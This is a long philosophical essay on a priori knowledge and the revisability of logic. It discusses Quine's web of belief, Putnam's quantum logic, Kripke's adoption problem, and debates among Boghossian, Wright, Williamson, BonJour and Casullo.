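Boghossian agrees with Quine in rejecting the metaphysical idea that meaning alone can make a statement true. Our conventions determine what the sentence "either snow is white or it isn't" means, but what it expresses was true before anyone spoke. He also quotes Gilbert Harman, who suggested that "copper is copper" is true partly because everything is identical to itself. If that is right, Ayer was wrong to infer that a priori truths don't describe the world. They may describe features so general that every situation has them.

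Boghossian defended the epistemic idea as an explanation of how people know logic and definitions. He argued that Quine could reject it only by denying that there are facts about what words mean, which few philosophers are willing to do. Twenty years later, in *Postscript*, he was less confident. Someone can understand "red" without having the concept of green, or the other way around, so understanding the two words does not seem enough to explain how people know that nothing is red and green all over. He was also unsure how understanding justifies anything. Most people accept that anyone who knows something also believes it, but some experts on knowledge deny this, and they understand the claim as well as anyone.

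### The web of belief

Quine argues that statements can be tested against observation only in groups, a position called *holism*. He therefore rejects a definition an empiricist might offer, that an analytic statement is one that every possible experience confirms, because it assumes that each statement has its own set of experiences that would count for or against it. He compares our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges, which later writers usually call a web of belief. "There are brick houses on Elm Street" is near the edge because a walk down the street could easily make us give it up. Physics is further in, and logic and mathematics are close to the centre.

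The orbit of Mercury shows how this works. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, mainly because other planets pull on Mercury. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that this point moves about 43 arcseconds per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) further than they had calculated. Their calculation relied on at least five premises:

- Gravity weakens with the square of the distance.
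- No unknown matter near the Sun disturbs Mercury.
- The Sun is almost perfectly round.
- The records of Mercury's position are accurate.
- The mathematics and logic behind the calculation are sound.

Together these premises led to a false prediction, so at least one was false, but logic alone could not show which. Le Verrier gave up the second and looked for his planet Vulcan. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the first, because the discrepancy would disappear if gravity weakened with the distance to the power 2.00000016. Others suspected that the Sun was slightly flattened. Someone determined to keep all the premises could have blamed the observers or, as a last resort, changed the rules of arithmetic. In the end Einstein replaced Newton's law. Verhaegh's *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* contrasts this with the discovery of Neptune, which saved Newton's law.

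Quine concludes that people can keep any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. He also concludes that no statement is immune to revision, since even a law of logic is a belief they could change. He mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle ("either p or not p"), and sees no difference in principle between this and Einstein's replacement of Newton's theory. People prefer changes that keep their beliefs simple and disturb as few of them as possible. Hardly anyone would change arithmetic to explain Mercury's orbit, because the change would affect every other calculation.

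This also led Quine to reject Carnap's distinction between two kinds of question. He agreed that people accept numbers or classes because it is convenient to talk about them, but thought they accept scientific hypotheses for the same sort of reason. For Quine, the question of whether there are classes differs only in degree from the question of whether there are centaurs.

### How much does holism show?

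Verhaegh reports an objection by Elliott Sober. A woman who takes a pregnancy test assumes that tests of this kind are reliable. If the result surprises her, she may suspect a false positive, but she would need a different experiment before she could reasonably conclude that such tests are unreliable. Verhaegh answers that Quine was only making a point about logic, namely that the woman could reject that assumption without contradicting herself, whether or not it would be reasonable. This answers Sober, but it also makes Quine's first conclusion much less interesting, because the fact that someone could consistently keep a belief is no reason to keep it.

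Adolf Grünbaum argued that in some cases people can keep a belief only by changing what their words mean. Suppose someone says buttermilk is highly poisonous, then sees people drink it and stay healthy. She can keep her sentence by using "buttermilk" to mean arsenic. In a 1962 letter to Grünbaum, Quine conceded that his thesis was probably trivial. He did not mind including cases like this one, because he doubted there was a firm line between changing a meaning and changing a belief.

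Grice and Strawson use that line to answer Quine's second conclusion. If people started calling everyone who lives alone a bachelor, they would stop accepting the sentence "no bachelor is married", but they would not have found out that their old belief was false. A sentence can therefore be open to revision even if it now expresses an analytic truth.

Quine's doubt is more convincing in other cases. "Atoms have no parts" once looked like a definition, since the Greek word behind "atom" means "uncuttable". When physicists began to describe the parts of atoms, it was unclear whether they had changed the meaning of "atom" or learned something about atoms. Grice and Strawson allow that there may be scientific cases in which it is pointless to ask which has happened. Such cases show that the boundary between statements true by definition and empirical claims is vague, but not that "no bachelor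 is married" is on the same side of it as Newton's law.

### Quine's later view

In 1991 Quine called his early statement of holism "needlessly strong". He now thought that a cluster of statements is usually enough to imply a prediction. Astronomers who calculate Mercury's orbit, for example, do not rely on biology. Verhaegh argues that this was a change of emphasis. Quine still thought it true "in a legalistic sort of way" that every prediction involves the whole of science, since people could always respond to a failed prediction by changing the logic or language that all the clusters share. He no longer thought this was worth stressing.

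Quine also seemed to become more protective of logic. In 1970 he wrote that someone who denies the law of non-contradiction (that a claim and its negation are not both true) only changes the subject. Soon afterwards he accepted a limited form of analyticity, in which a sentence is analytic for a speaker if she learned that it is true by learning to use its words. He thought that this covered basic logic, because someone who accepts "p and q" but rejects p has not learned how to use "and". In *Empiricism and the A Priori*, Aune (2008) imagines a boy whose mother tells him that a bachelor is an unmarried man, and who works out that no bachelor is married. Aune points out that the boy needed logic to reach this conclusion from his mother's answer, so he cannot have learned logic in the same way.

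Quine did not think that this made logic any safer, though it sounds like a return to Carnap. In his view, a change in basic logic changes both meaning and theory. Kemp explains that, for Quine, people can have good reasons to give up even an analytic sentence. They may learn a word and a mistaken theory together, as children once could have learned that atoms have no parts.

### From "revisable" to "empirical"

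Even if Quine is right that people could have good reasons to revise any law of logic, it does not follow that logic rests on observation, because people also revise their beliefs in response to arguments. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed Gottlob Frege that an axiom in Frege's system led to a contradiction, and both could see without an experiment that the system had to change.

Even if an observation could make people give up a law of logic, the law could still be weakly, though not strongly, a priori. Boghossian draws the same distinction. He regards the weaker notion as the core of the a priori and thinks Quine mainly doubted the stronger one.

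Quine also argues that logic and mathematics help scientists derive predictions, and so are supported when those predictions come true. This argument has some force for mathematics, but it is hard to apply to logic because, as Quine himself noticed, a logical truth adds nothing to what a group of statements implies. If we remove "if it is sunny, it is sunny" from the premises about Mercury, the same predictions follow, so it is difficult to see how their success could support that logical truth. Verhaegh replies on Quine's behalf that scientists could still change their rules of inference, and so give up a logical truth indirectly. That would defend the claim that logic is open to revision, but it does not explain how observation supports the logic we have.

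### Does the principle apply to itself?

The claim that no statement is immune to revision must itself be open to revision. This is consistent, since a claim can be open to revision and still be true. The philosopher Jerrold Katz saw a deeper problem in Quine's account of revision, which he thought rests on three principles: people must remove contradictions from their beliefs, they may do so by giving up any belief, and they should choose the simplest change.

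Suppose someone uses these principles to argue against the first of them. Her beliefs contradict her observations, so she has to change something, and the simplest change is to stop objecting to contradictions. But she had to change something only because she objected to contradictions. So if her conclusion is right, one of her premises is wrong. Katz inferred that Quine's method can never justify giving up this principle, even though every belief is open to revision according to the method.

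Mark Colyvan replied that Katz had ignored the logic of belief revision. One could develop this reply by saying that people can use their old principles to decide to adopt new ones, just as a parliament can use its existing voting rules to adopt different ones. *The logic of Quinean revisability* (2010) describes consistent formal systems that meet Quine's conditions for revisability, which supports the view that his position is coherent.

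The belief that some beliefs are revisable may still be an exception. Anyone who gave it up for good reasons would show that a belief can be revised, so it seems that nobody could reasonably abandon it. If so, Quine's claim is slightly too strong. But the exception would not help someone who wants to exempt geometry or a theory of what exists from revision.

### Popper and Quine

Popper and Quine both thought that scientists never finally establish their theories, and both knew that a failed prediction may be the fault of an auxiliary assumption. Popper was more optimistic about finding the fault. Verhaegh quotes him as saying that the earlier successes of our theories often help us work out which part an experiment has refuted. Popper would also have distrusted Quine's preference for small changes, since an ad hoc excuse is often the smallest change available.

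They disagree mainly about logic. Popper thought of logic as the instrument of criticism. To refute a theory, a scientist has to infer from a false prediction that the theory implying it is false. Someone who could reject this inference whenever it was inconvenient would never have to give up a theory. Popper therefore recommended that critics use the strongest logic they have, to make their criticism as severe as possible. He also warned against tolerating contradictions, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a theory that contained one would rule nothing out.

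This is a good reason not to change logic merely to save a favourite theory, but it concerns what critics need and does not show that the logic they use is correct. Quine could agree that people need some logic whenever they compare a theory with observations, but deny that it must always be the same one. By Popper's standards, the proposal to weaken logic to remove a difficulty in quantum mechanics looks like a way to avoid criticism. Quine saw it as one possible repair, which physicists should accept if it made their theories simpler overall and did not cause too much trouble elsewhere.

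## Whether observation could overturn logic

Quine mentioned in passing that quantum mechanics might be a reason to change logic. Hilary Putnam developed the idea in "Is Logic Empirical?" (1968). He argued that physicists had good reason to drop a law of classical logic, the standard system in textbooks, just as Einstein had given them good reason to drop Euclid's geometry as a description of space.

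### Putnam's quantum logic

Putnam wanted to drop the *distributive law*, by which "A, and either B or C" implies "either A and B, or A and C". For example, if it is raining and today is either Monday or Tuesday, then either it is raining and today is Monday, or it is raining and today is Tuesday.

Electrons have a property called *spin*, which physicists can measure along any axis. The result is always up or down along the vertical axis, and left or right along a horizontal one. If an electron has just given the result "up", a second vertical measurement will give "up" again, but a horizontal one is equally likely to give "left" or "right". After the horizontal measurement, the next vertical result is unpredictable. In quantum mechanics, no state of an electron fixes both results in advance.

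We can draw these states as lines through the centre of a sheet of paper. "Up" runs north–south, "down" runs east–west, and "left" and "right" are the two diagonals. In quantum logic, "and" means the part that two statements share. Two different lines share only the central point, which does not stand for any state, so "up and left" is never true. A statement can cover only the central point, a line through it or the whole sheet, and "or" means the smallest of these that contains both statements. "Left or right" therefore covers the whole sheet and is true of every electron.

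| Statement | Part of the sheet | True of an electron in the "up" state? |
|---|---|---|
| Up | North–south line | Yes |
| Left or right | Whole sheet | Yes |
| Up, and either left or right | North–south line | Yes |
| Up and left | Central point | No |
| Up and right | Central point | No |
| Either up and left, or up and right | Central point | No |

The third statement is true and the last is false, so the distributive law fails. In *How to Think Quantum-Logically*, Putnam gives a similar example about a particle called Oscar. He accepts that Oscar has a position and that it has a momentum, but denies that there is any position and momentum that it has together.

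Putnam thought giving up the distributive law would remove some of the strangeness of quantum mechanics. Suppose an electron in the "up" state already has a horizontal spin before anyone measures it. By the distributive law, it is either up and left or up and right, but quantum mechanics has no such states. A physicist who keeps the law may have to say that the measurement disturbs or creates the value it was supposed to reveal. Putnam found this harder to believe than a change in logic.

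Maudlin (2018) recalls in *The Labyrinth of Quantum Theory* that Putnam also hoped to explain the two-slit experiment. Electrons sent one at a time towards a barrier with two slits build up a striped pattern on a screen behind it. The pattern is not the sum of the patterns that each slit produces when the other is closed. People expect the sum because they use the distributive law to reason that if an electron landed at a certain spot and went through one slit or the other, then either it landed there and went through the first slit, or it landed there and went through the second.

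### Why most philosophers rejected it

One objection is that Putnam changed the meaning of "or". In his logic, "left or right" is true of an electron in the "up" state, although its line is neither the left diagonal nor the right one. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, consider the possibility that Putnam was replacing "and" and "or" with new operations, in which case he would not have refuted the distributive law. They also doubt that anyone can understand the new operations as ways of joining two thoughts.

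The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson distrusts objections of this kind. In *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, he points out that quantum logicians accuse classical logicians of making mistakes with the ordinary word "or", which would make no sense if the quantum logicians had only introduced a new word. He is probably right about what Putnam meant. But Putnam still needed to show that the lines on the sheet describe the ordinary "or", and the mathematics does not show this.

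Hellman (1980), in *Quantum Logic and Meaning*, asks why quantum logic does not apply to numbers and sets if it is the real logic. The question is awkward for Putnam because physicists use ordinary mathematics, including the distributive law, to calculate the predictions of quantum mechanics. If the law holds for numbers but not for electrons, he has to explain why.

It is also unclear how much the new logic explains. Saying that the electron is "left or right", but neither "up and left" nor "up and right", does not explain why a measurement gives "left". Some theories describe what happens in a measurement and keep classical logic, such as the one David Bohm published in 1952, in which particles always have definite positions.

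Putnam modified his view and eventually gave it up. According to *Anti‐Exceptionalism about Logic (Part I)* (Martin and Hjortland, 2024), Quine never accepted it, because he thought too much that was familiar would be lost, but he still treated it as a good example of how observation could count against a law of logic. The failure of this proposal does not show that every such proposal must fail.

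### Kripke's adoption problem

Saul Kripke thought that Quine and Putnam had made a more basic mistake. In a 1974 lecture, published as *The Question of Logic* (Kripke 2024), he argued that nobody can adopt a logic the way scientists adopt a hypothesis, because working out what any hypothesis implies already requires logic.

He imagines someone, whom later writers call Harry, who does not see that "all ravens are black" implies "this raven is black". We might tell Harry the rule of *universal instantiation*, which says that every universal statement implies each of its instances. Harry believes us. But the rule is itself a universal statement, and to apply it to the statement about ravens he has to move from "every universal statement" to "this universal statement", which is the kind of step he cannot take. *Modus ponens*, the rule that allows us to infer q from "p" and "if p, then q", raises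 a similar difficulty. The rule says that *if* we have two such premises, *then* we may draw the conclusion, so someone who never reasons from "if" to "then" cannot apply it.

Boghossian and Wright separate two claims in Quine's view of logic. The *empirical confirmation* thesis is that only experience can support logical laws. The *empirical revision* thesis is that experience alone can give people good reason to revise any of them. Someone who thinks logic is weakly but not strongly a priori could reject the first and accept the second.

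They think Kripke's argument does not affect the first thesis. Harry's neighbours may have been born with the habit of applying general statements to particular cases, or picked it up as children, and Quine could still say that the habit's success in science supports it. The argument threatens the second thesis, since people who revise their logic for a reason usually state a new rule and then try to follow it.

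Boghossian and Wright also think the argument can be resisted. It assumes that Harry must have the habit before he hears the rule, but perhaps hearing the rule could give him the habit and the ability to apply the rule at the same time. It also assumes that people follow a rule by inferring from it what to do. This cannot be true of every rule, because if each inference followed a rule, and following a rule always took another inference, nobody could finish an inference. A tennis player who has decided to come to the net after every first serve, for example, does not seem to work out what his plan requires each time he serves.

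### A second version of the problem

Boghossian and Wright's own version does not rely on these assumptions. Harry understands "all" to some extent. He can look at a tray and report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but his understanding does not commit him to calling any particular biscuit on it a chocolate finger. To tell him the rule, we have to use "all" or an equivalent word. If he understands that word in his old way, the rule does not require anything new of him. If he understands it as we do, he was already committed to the inference and has only noticed the commitment. Either way, he has not adopted a new rule on the basis of its content.

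They apply this to any logical word that people cannot explain without using it. We could define "all ravens are black" as "there is no raven that is not black", but Harry would then need to understand "there is" and "not".

They conclude that basic logical rules cannot have only empirical support. If Harry's understanding of "all" already commits him to the rule, he has a reason to accept it that does not come from observation. He is like someone who realises for the first time that if one town is downstream of a second, and the second is downstream of a third, then the first is downstream of the third. If his understanding does not commit him to the rule, he cannot apply it, so he cannot discover that it leads to successful predictions.

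The second half of this argument seems to need more support. Boghossian and Wright accept that Harry could acquire the habit in another way, such as training. He could then notice that his predictions had improved. They have shown that he cannot acquire the habit by being told the rule, but they have not shown that success could never support a habit he already has.

A follower of Quine can also say that we learn from experience which logical concepts to use. Euclid's "straight line" and the "straight line" of curved geometry may each have rules that are true by definition, but physicists still had to find out which concept fits space. Boghossian and Wright answer that logic does not divide into pure and applied parts as geometry does. They add that logical rules also cover imaginary situations in which the laws of physics fail, and success in the actual world seems to be weak evidence about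 those situations.

### Rules that every revision needs

Boghossian and Wright's argument against the revision thesis is stronger. Suppose a physicist derives a false prediction from her theory and blames modus ponens, which she used in the derivation. She sees a problem only because she trusts the derivation. If modus ponens is unreliable, she no longer has any reason to think her theory made the false prediction. Her reason for giving up modus ponens therefore disappears along with the rule, whereas a parliament's decision to change its voting rules stays in force after the old rules are gone.

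Joshua Schechter compared modus ponens to a witness who says "I am unreliable". We can conclude that the witness is unreliable without trusting him, because if he is reliable, what he says is true, and otherwise he is unreliable anyway. Boghossian and Wright reply that the physicist's derivation also used many other premises. If modus ponens is reliable, the false prediction shows that one of those premises is wrong. So she cannot conclude, as we can about the witness, that modus ponens is unreliable either way.

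Most logical laws do not have this protection. The physicist could add the distributive law as a premise and derive the false prediction using only modus ponens and universal instantiation. She could then blame the distributive law without relying on it. This argument therefore exempts only these two rules, or something like them, and would not have ruled out Putnam's proposal.

Even these rules may need exceptions. Some students, faced with apparent counterexamples to modus ponens, suggest that it works only when p is not itself an "if" statement. Boghossian and Wright answer that the restricted rule still applies to every case that meets its condition, so anyone who follows it still reasons from a general rule to a particular case, and from "if" to "then". This defends a way of reasoning more than any exact statement of a rule. Quine said that no *statement* is immune to revision, but he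 could accept that people need some basic reasoning skills to revise anything. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) similarly argue that people who have such skills can revise their logic rationally, and that this is consistent with Quine's philosophy even if nobody could adopt the skills.

Boghossian and Wright admit that their argument does not explain how anyone knows the exempt rules are sound. Even if people cannot do without a rule, it may still be incorrect. Another reason for caution, suggested by an abstract on the Saul Kripke Center's website, is that the adoption argument also applies to rules about truth that are strong enough to produce paradoxes.

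### Accepting a logic as a change of habits

Williamson agrees with Kripke that people cannot adopt a logic from scratch by reading its rules. But he thinks that they can *accept* one, and that doing so is much like accepting a scientific theory. The theory that species evolve by natural selection implies very little about any particular species, but biologists who accept it are disposed to look for explanations of a certain kind, and to believe them when the evidence is good. Similarly, someone who accepts a rule of logic is disposed to follow it when reasoning, though she may still make exceptions. Williamson is willing to say that everything is identical to itself, but reluctant to infer that Satan is identical to himself, because he does not believe in Satan.

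People can change such habits. A child who notices that 3/3 and 5/5 equal 1, and that 0/3 and 0/5 equal 0, may assume both patterns always hold. The patterns give different answers for 0/0, so she learns to restrict them. An adult who becomes convinced that nobody should assert "p or not p" without a way to establish one side can train himself to stop relying on that law. People can also imitate those who reason differently, see where this leads, and decide which way of reasoning they prefer. Williamson thinks this can be as rational as a change of theory in science.

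His examples show that people can change their logic for reasons, but they do not refute Boghossian and Wright, who allow that people can acquire habits by imitation. The child restricts two patterns in arithmetic, and the adult gives up a law he does not need for comparing a theory with observations. Neither stops applying general rules to particular cases. Williamson has argued elsewhere that someone can understand "if" and still reject modus ponens, but it does not follow that observation could give her a good reason to reject it in every form.

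### Weighing theories without observation

Williamson defends *anti-exceptionalism about logic*, the view that people support and revise logical theories in the same way as scientific ones. Martin and Hjortland distinguish two versions. In the *methodological* version, logicians choose between theories much as scientists do, by comparing how well they fit the evidence and how simple, strong and unified they are. In the *evidential* version, logic and science rest on the same kind of evidence, which Quine thought ultimately comes from the senses. Quine accepted both versions, but many recent defenders accept only the methodological one.

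An argument that Williamson discusses shows how the first can hold without the second:

1. There are no unicorns.
2. So there is no unicorn that is not white.
3. So every unicorn is white.
4. So some unicorn is white.

Each step can seem correct, but the conclusion contradicts the first line. Modern logicians reject the last step and hold that "every unicorn is white" is true if there are no unicorns. Some medieval logicians kept the last step and denied that the third line is true in that case. Logicians choose between these answers by comparing whole theories to find the one that handles other arguments most simply. They may have to give up something that seemed obvious, but they don't have to check whether unicorns exist.

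The logician Graham Priest says the data for logic are our intuitions about whether particular arguments are valid. Williamson counts anything we know as evidence, including physics and what we know about possibility. For example, we know that if someone can run and cannot fly, she can run without flying. Both think logical theories are provisional, but neither thinks all the evidence for them has to come from observation.

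Logic could therefore be both provisional and weakly a priori. Even Boghossian and Wright, who oppose Quine, accept that paradoxes can lead logicians to revise logic on a priori grounds.

### What counts as evidence for a logic?

If people choose a logic by weighing evidence, they need to know what the evidence is. In *What counts as evidence for a logical theory?*, Hjortland (2019) examines three candidates for this evidence and argues that none clearly favours classical logic.

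The first is intuition. Most people think it correct to infer from "Napoleon is in Strasbourg" and "if he is in Strasbourg, he is in France" that Napoleon is in France. But this is only one instance of modus ponens, and the rule covers every instance. Psychologists have also found that people are more likely to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion. Intuitions are least stable where logicians disagree, for example about whether a contradiction implies every statement.

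The second candidate is the success of theories that combine a logic with well-supported claims about the world. If such a theory leads to a clearly false conclusion, this counts against the logic as well as the claims. Putnam argued this way, and Hjortland thinks the debate partly vindicates the method even though Putnam lost.

Hjortland thinks the best case of this kind against classical logic comes from paradoxes about truth rather than physics. It seems obvious that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. But applying this principle to "this sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction in classical logic. Some logicians restrict the principle, while others give up "p or not p" for such sentences. An experiment seems unlikely to settle which response is better.

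Observation cannot settle every dispute between logicians, because sometimes both sides expect the same observations. Classical logicians say that a contradiction implies everything, because a contradiction is never true and so the inference never leads from truth to falsehood. Some of their opponents agree that it never does, but say that the premises of a valid argument must also be relevant to its conclusion.

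The third candidate is the role of classical logic in mathematics. Science needs mathematics, and mathematicians use classical logic in their proofs, so the success of science might seem to support classical logic. Hjortland replies that mathematicians need "p or not p" only for mathematical statements. A logician can accept it for numbers and still reject it for paradoxical sentences or vague ones such as "this is a heap".

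Williamson thinks this answer is too easy. When physicists apply a theorem, they replace its variables with words for things like clouds and planets, and many of these words are vague. A logician who rejects a classical law for vague sentences cannot assume that the applied theorem still holds. She has to work out, by proof rather than experiment, how much of applied mathematics she can rebuild without that law.

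## Rational insight and the case against it

If people know some laws of logic without observation, something else must explain how they know them. Rationalists answer that people have *rational insight*, a capacity to see that certain claims are true by understanding them. For example, someone who thinks about red and green sees that nothing could be both colors all over. Laurence BonJour defends this view in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998). He argues that anyone who rejects all a priori justification is left with hardly any justified beliefs.

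### BonJour's argument from scepticism

Casullo (2000), in *The Coherence of Empiricism*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Observation directly justifies only beliefs about particular things at particular places and times.
2. Unless some beliefs that go further are also justified, scepticism is true, and we know almost nothing.
3. To justify a belief that goes further, people have to infer it from what they have observed.
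4. Such an inference relies on a principle that those observations cannot justify.
5. So either some principles are justified a priori, or scepticism is true.

Suppose a woman sees a wet street in the morning and concludes that it rained overnight. She did not see the rain, so she relies on a principle such as "if the whole street is wet in the morning, it has probably rained". She may have learned this from earlier mornings. But then she has to assume that this morning resembles those, and no earlier morning could have shown her that. (This is Hume's problem of induction.)

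Casullo thinks a parallel to BonJour's argument counts against rationalism too. Even if rational insight directly justifies some beliefs, people still need a principle to draw further conclusions from them. A rationalist will say that a second insight justifies this principle, but an empiricist can equally say that a second experience justifies her own principle. BonJour therefore has to show that experience can never directly justify a general principle.

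His reason seems to be that we only experience particular things, such as this red ball and that green leaf. Rationalists say thought is different, because we can think about redness itself as well as red things. They then have to explain how the mind grasps redness. This grasp cannot work like eyesight, since we only see things that affect our eyes, and a property by itself does not affect anything.

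BonJour suggests that triangularity is somehow a component of any thought about triangles, although the thought is not itself triangular. Casullo replies that this explains at most how people think about triangular *things*. If thinking about triangular things can justify a general claim, it is unclear why seeing them could not. If such thinking can't justify a general claim, BonJour has yet to explain how people grasp triangularity itself.

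Casullo is right that rationalists have not explained insight, but this does not make the empiricist's alternative plausible. Thinking about red and green seems to give people a reason to believe that nothing is both colours all over, whereas seeing one red ball does not seem to.

Followers of Quine instead hold that a belief is justified if it belongs to a system that fits experience, is simple, explains a great deal and preserves most of what people already believed. BonJour asks why such a system should be more likely to be true. Quine's followers would give up empiricism if they answered a priori, and they would have to rely on the same standards to give an empirical answer.

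Casullo points out that someone could ask BonJour why claims that seem evident to reason should be more likely to be true. BonJour replies that an apparent insight is by itself an excellent reason to believe a claim, and that anyone who demands a further reason is refusing to take insight seriously. A follower of Quine could say the same about simplicity. Both sides then rely on something they cannot support without circularity, but BonJour's argument works only if the empiricist is worse off.

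Casullo recommends that rationalists look for empirical evidence that insight is reliable. They accept two sources of justification, so they can use one to check the other, while an empiricist can only check experience against more experience. Rationalists would first have to agree on what insight is. Some describe it as a direct view of properties, some as an inability to think that a claim is false, and others as an inclination to believe that comes from understanding. They would also have to count its failures, such as one of Frege's axioms, which Russell showed to be inconsistent.

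BonJour objects that beliefs based on insight would no longer be a priori if they needed such evidence. Casullo answers that the evidence would support the rationalist's *theory* of insight, and that people could have insights without that evidence. In the same way, someone can see a cup on the table without having read any research on eyesight.

### Intuitions as evidence

George Bealer defends rationalism by looking at what philosophers, logicians and mathematicians already do. He starts from the premise that intuitions are evidence (Bealer 1996). To have an intuition, in his sense, is for something to seem true, which is different from believing it. It can still seem obvious that every condition picks out a set, even to someone who knows that this leads to Russell's contradiction, just as two lines in an optical illusion can look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them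 equal.

Bealer argues that empiricists who reject this premise defeat themselves. They say that only experience is evidence, but no experience shows this. Philosophers test a theory of evidence by checking whether it classifies particular cases correctly, for example whether it counts a lucky guess as unjustified. They decide which classification is correct by how the case seems to them. An empiricist who ignores how such cases seem has very little to support her own theory.

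Casullo discusses the objection in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori* that empiricists could count intuitions as evidence too. They might treat an intuition like an experienced doctor's hunch, which patients have reason to trust because such hunches have usually been right. Bealer's argument may therefore show that philosophers need intuitions without showing that intuitions provide *a priori* justification.

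Bealer also tries to explain why intuitions are evidence. He thinks that fully possessing a concept includes a capacity for intuitions about how it applies, and that these intuitions are mostly true under good enough conditions. Someone whose intuitions about when a person knows something were all wrong, even after careful thought, would not fully possess the concept of knowledge. This account connects intuition with truth, but only for thinkers who fully possess the concept and think well enough. It does not establish how close actual people come to meeting those conditions.

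### Why insight should match the facts

Schechter, in *The Theoretical Significance of the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction*, separates what justifies a belief from what explains why it is true. When someone sees a red apple, its appearance justifies her belief that it is there, and her belief is true because the apple caused it. The same explanation doesn't work for the belief that 7 is prime, because the number 7 does not cause anyone to believe this.

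One challenge to rational insight is named after the philosophers Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field. Mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true. If numbers exist outside space and time and have no effects, it is hard to see why the beliefs should match the facts. Field compares this to someone who has no contact with a remote village in Nepal but is always right about what happens there. We would expect an explanation, and if we became convinced that none was possible, we would start to doubt that the person was right.

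The necessity of mathematical truths explains why 7 + 5 could not have been 13, but not why people believe that it is 12. Proofs provide only part of that explanation, because they show that a theorem is true if the axioms are, and people need some other reason to believe the axioms.

Many philosophers, including Boghossian in his earlier work, answer that understanding explains the match. If inferring p from "p and q" were unreliable, "and" would not mean what it does, so people who understand the word reason correctly with it, without any contact with abstract objects.

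But some words come with rules that lead people to false conclusions. People who used "Boche", an insulting word for a German, were ready to call any German a Boche and to conclude that any Boche was cruel. Someone can understand the word by knowing these rules, but it does not follow that Germans are cruel. Boghossian therefore limited his account to concepts that people can have without holding any further belief about the world that might be false.

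Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, thinks that this shows at most that people are not irresponsible when they follow such rules. They also need a reason to believe their conclusions, and Boghossian has not explained where that reason comes from.

Understanding explains even less in ethics. Boghossian came to think that someone like the Roman emperor Caligula could fully understand the word "wrong" and still see nothing wrong with torturing innocent people for pleasure. If so, understanding the word is not enough for other people to know that such torture is wrong. Boghossian now attributes this knowledge to intuition, though he once criticised BonJour for appealing to it. He then has to explain why moral intuitions match the moral facts, which is the original challenge again. Wright adds that this is a mystery only if both understanding leaves moral questions open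 and people have moral knowledge, and some philosophers deny one or the other.

The appeal to understanding is therefore most convincing for basic logic and much less convincing for the synthetic claims that divide rationalists from moderate empiricists.

### Williamson's mathematician

Timothy Williamson doubts that people have a special capacity for insight. Such a capacity would use energy and do little to help anyone survive, so it is unlikely to have evolved for its own sake. It could be a by-product of something useful, but he thinks it more likely that people do logic and mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

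Williamson (2024), in *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?*, imagines a mathematician who has an idea for a long proof late at night. She writes it down and goes to bed without knowing whether it works. The next morning she checks every step and finds no mistake, so she knows the theorem is true. Most philosophers would call this a priori knowledge.

To check a step, she looks at her notebook and sees that "if A, then C" and "A" are followed by "C", so the step is an instance of modus ponens. She recognises the pattern by sight, much as a chess grandmaster recognises a position. She probably acquired this ability through perception, perhaps by trial and error as she learned the language. She also uses it to learn that an instance of modus ponens is written *on this page*, which is clearly empirical knowledge.

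Williamson accepts that a priori and empirical knowledge differ, but he thinks the difference is no deeper than the one between red bicycles and all other bicycles. Painting a red bicycle green changes nothing important about it. He does not conclude that mathematics is empirical.

A rationalist might say that the mathematician could have checked the proof in her head. Williamson replies that many proofs are too long for this. Even when it is possible, picturing a formula uses the same ability to recognise patterns as seeing one, so if she puts down her notebook and pictures the next step, she has hardly switched to a different kind of knowledge.

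Another reply is that the marks on the page only give a mathematician access to the real proof, which is an abstract structure of thoughts. Williamson answers that people check proofs by their form, which is also why a computer can check them. A mathematician can write the same proof in English or Italian but still needs some language, just as a storyteller does.

Williamson says this view differs from Quine's empiricism, though the two may sound alike. Empiricists tend to play down what is innate, whereas he allows that the mind may have a rich innate structure. People's beliefs may depend on both that structure and their experience, so he thinks neither traditional label fits very well.

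### Is the difference superficial?

Boghossian (2020), in *Do We Have Reason to Doubt the Importance of the Distinction*, had already considered how a long proof can give a priori justification when people need memory and eyesight to follow it. He builds on Tyler Burge's distinction between two ways of using memory. Someone can remember *being told* that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066, which is evidence for the date. They can also simply remember that it was in 1066, in which case memory only preserves what they already knew. Boghossian thinks memory can preserve a step of a proof together with its justification, so a mathematician does not need to use facts about her own memory as evidence for the theorem. Much the same could be true of her notes.

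This works well when the notebook stores only steps the mathematician has already checked. But when Williamson's mathematician opens it in the morning, she does not yet know that the steps are valid, and she finds out by looking at them.

Schechter answers that the proof itself justifies the theorem and that experience only helps people grasp the proof. He also suggests a test for whether an experience is part of the justification for a belief. If strong evidence that the experience was misleading would defeat the justification, the experience is probably part of it.

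The mathematician seems to fail this test. Williamson points out that if someone told her she had been hallucinating for half the morning, she would no longer know whether she had a valid proof. Schechter allows exceptions to his test, and this may be one. News of the hallucinations might make her doubt her competence, as she would if she learned that someone had drugged her. Such news could defeat even an a priori justification, so the test does not settle the case either way.

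Most of the debate has been about an earlier example of Williamson's. A man called Norman has learned to recognise crimson things, red things and recent volumes of the reference book *Who's Who*. When asked whether all crimson things are red, he pictures something crimson, notices that it is red, and says yes. When asked whether all recent volumes of *Who's Who* are red, he pictures one, notices that it is red, and says yes again. According to Williamson, Norman knows the first claim a priori and the second empirically, although he found out both in almost exactly the same way.

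Boghossian denies that Norman could learn about *Who's Who* like this. Seeing one red volume would not tell him the colour of the others, and picturing one should not tell him more. Suppose Norman remembers that all the taxis in London were the same dark colour, but not whether they were black, brown or navy blue. He cannot find out which by picturing a taxi. If he knows what the volumes look like, he is remembering. Otherwise he needs a reason to think that they all share a colour and that he has pictured the right one, which only experience can give him. In the case of crimson, he needs to know that all its shades belong to a single broader colour, which he can know a priori.

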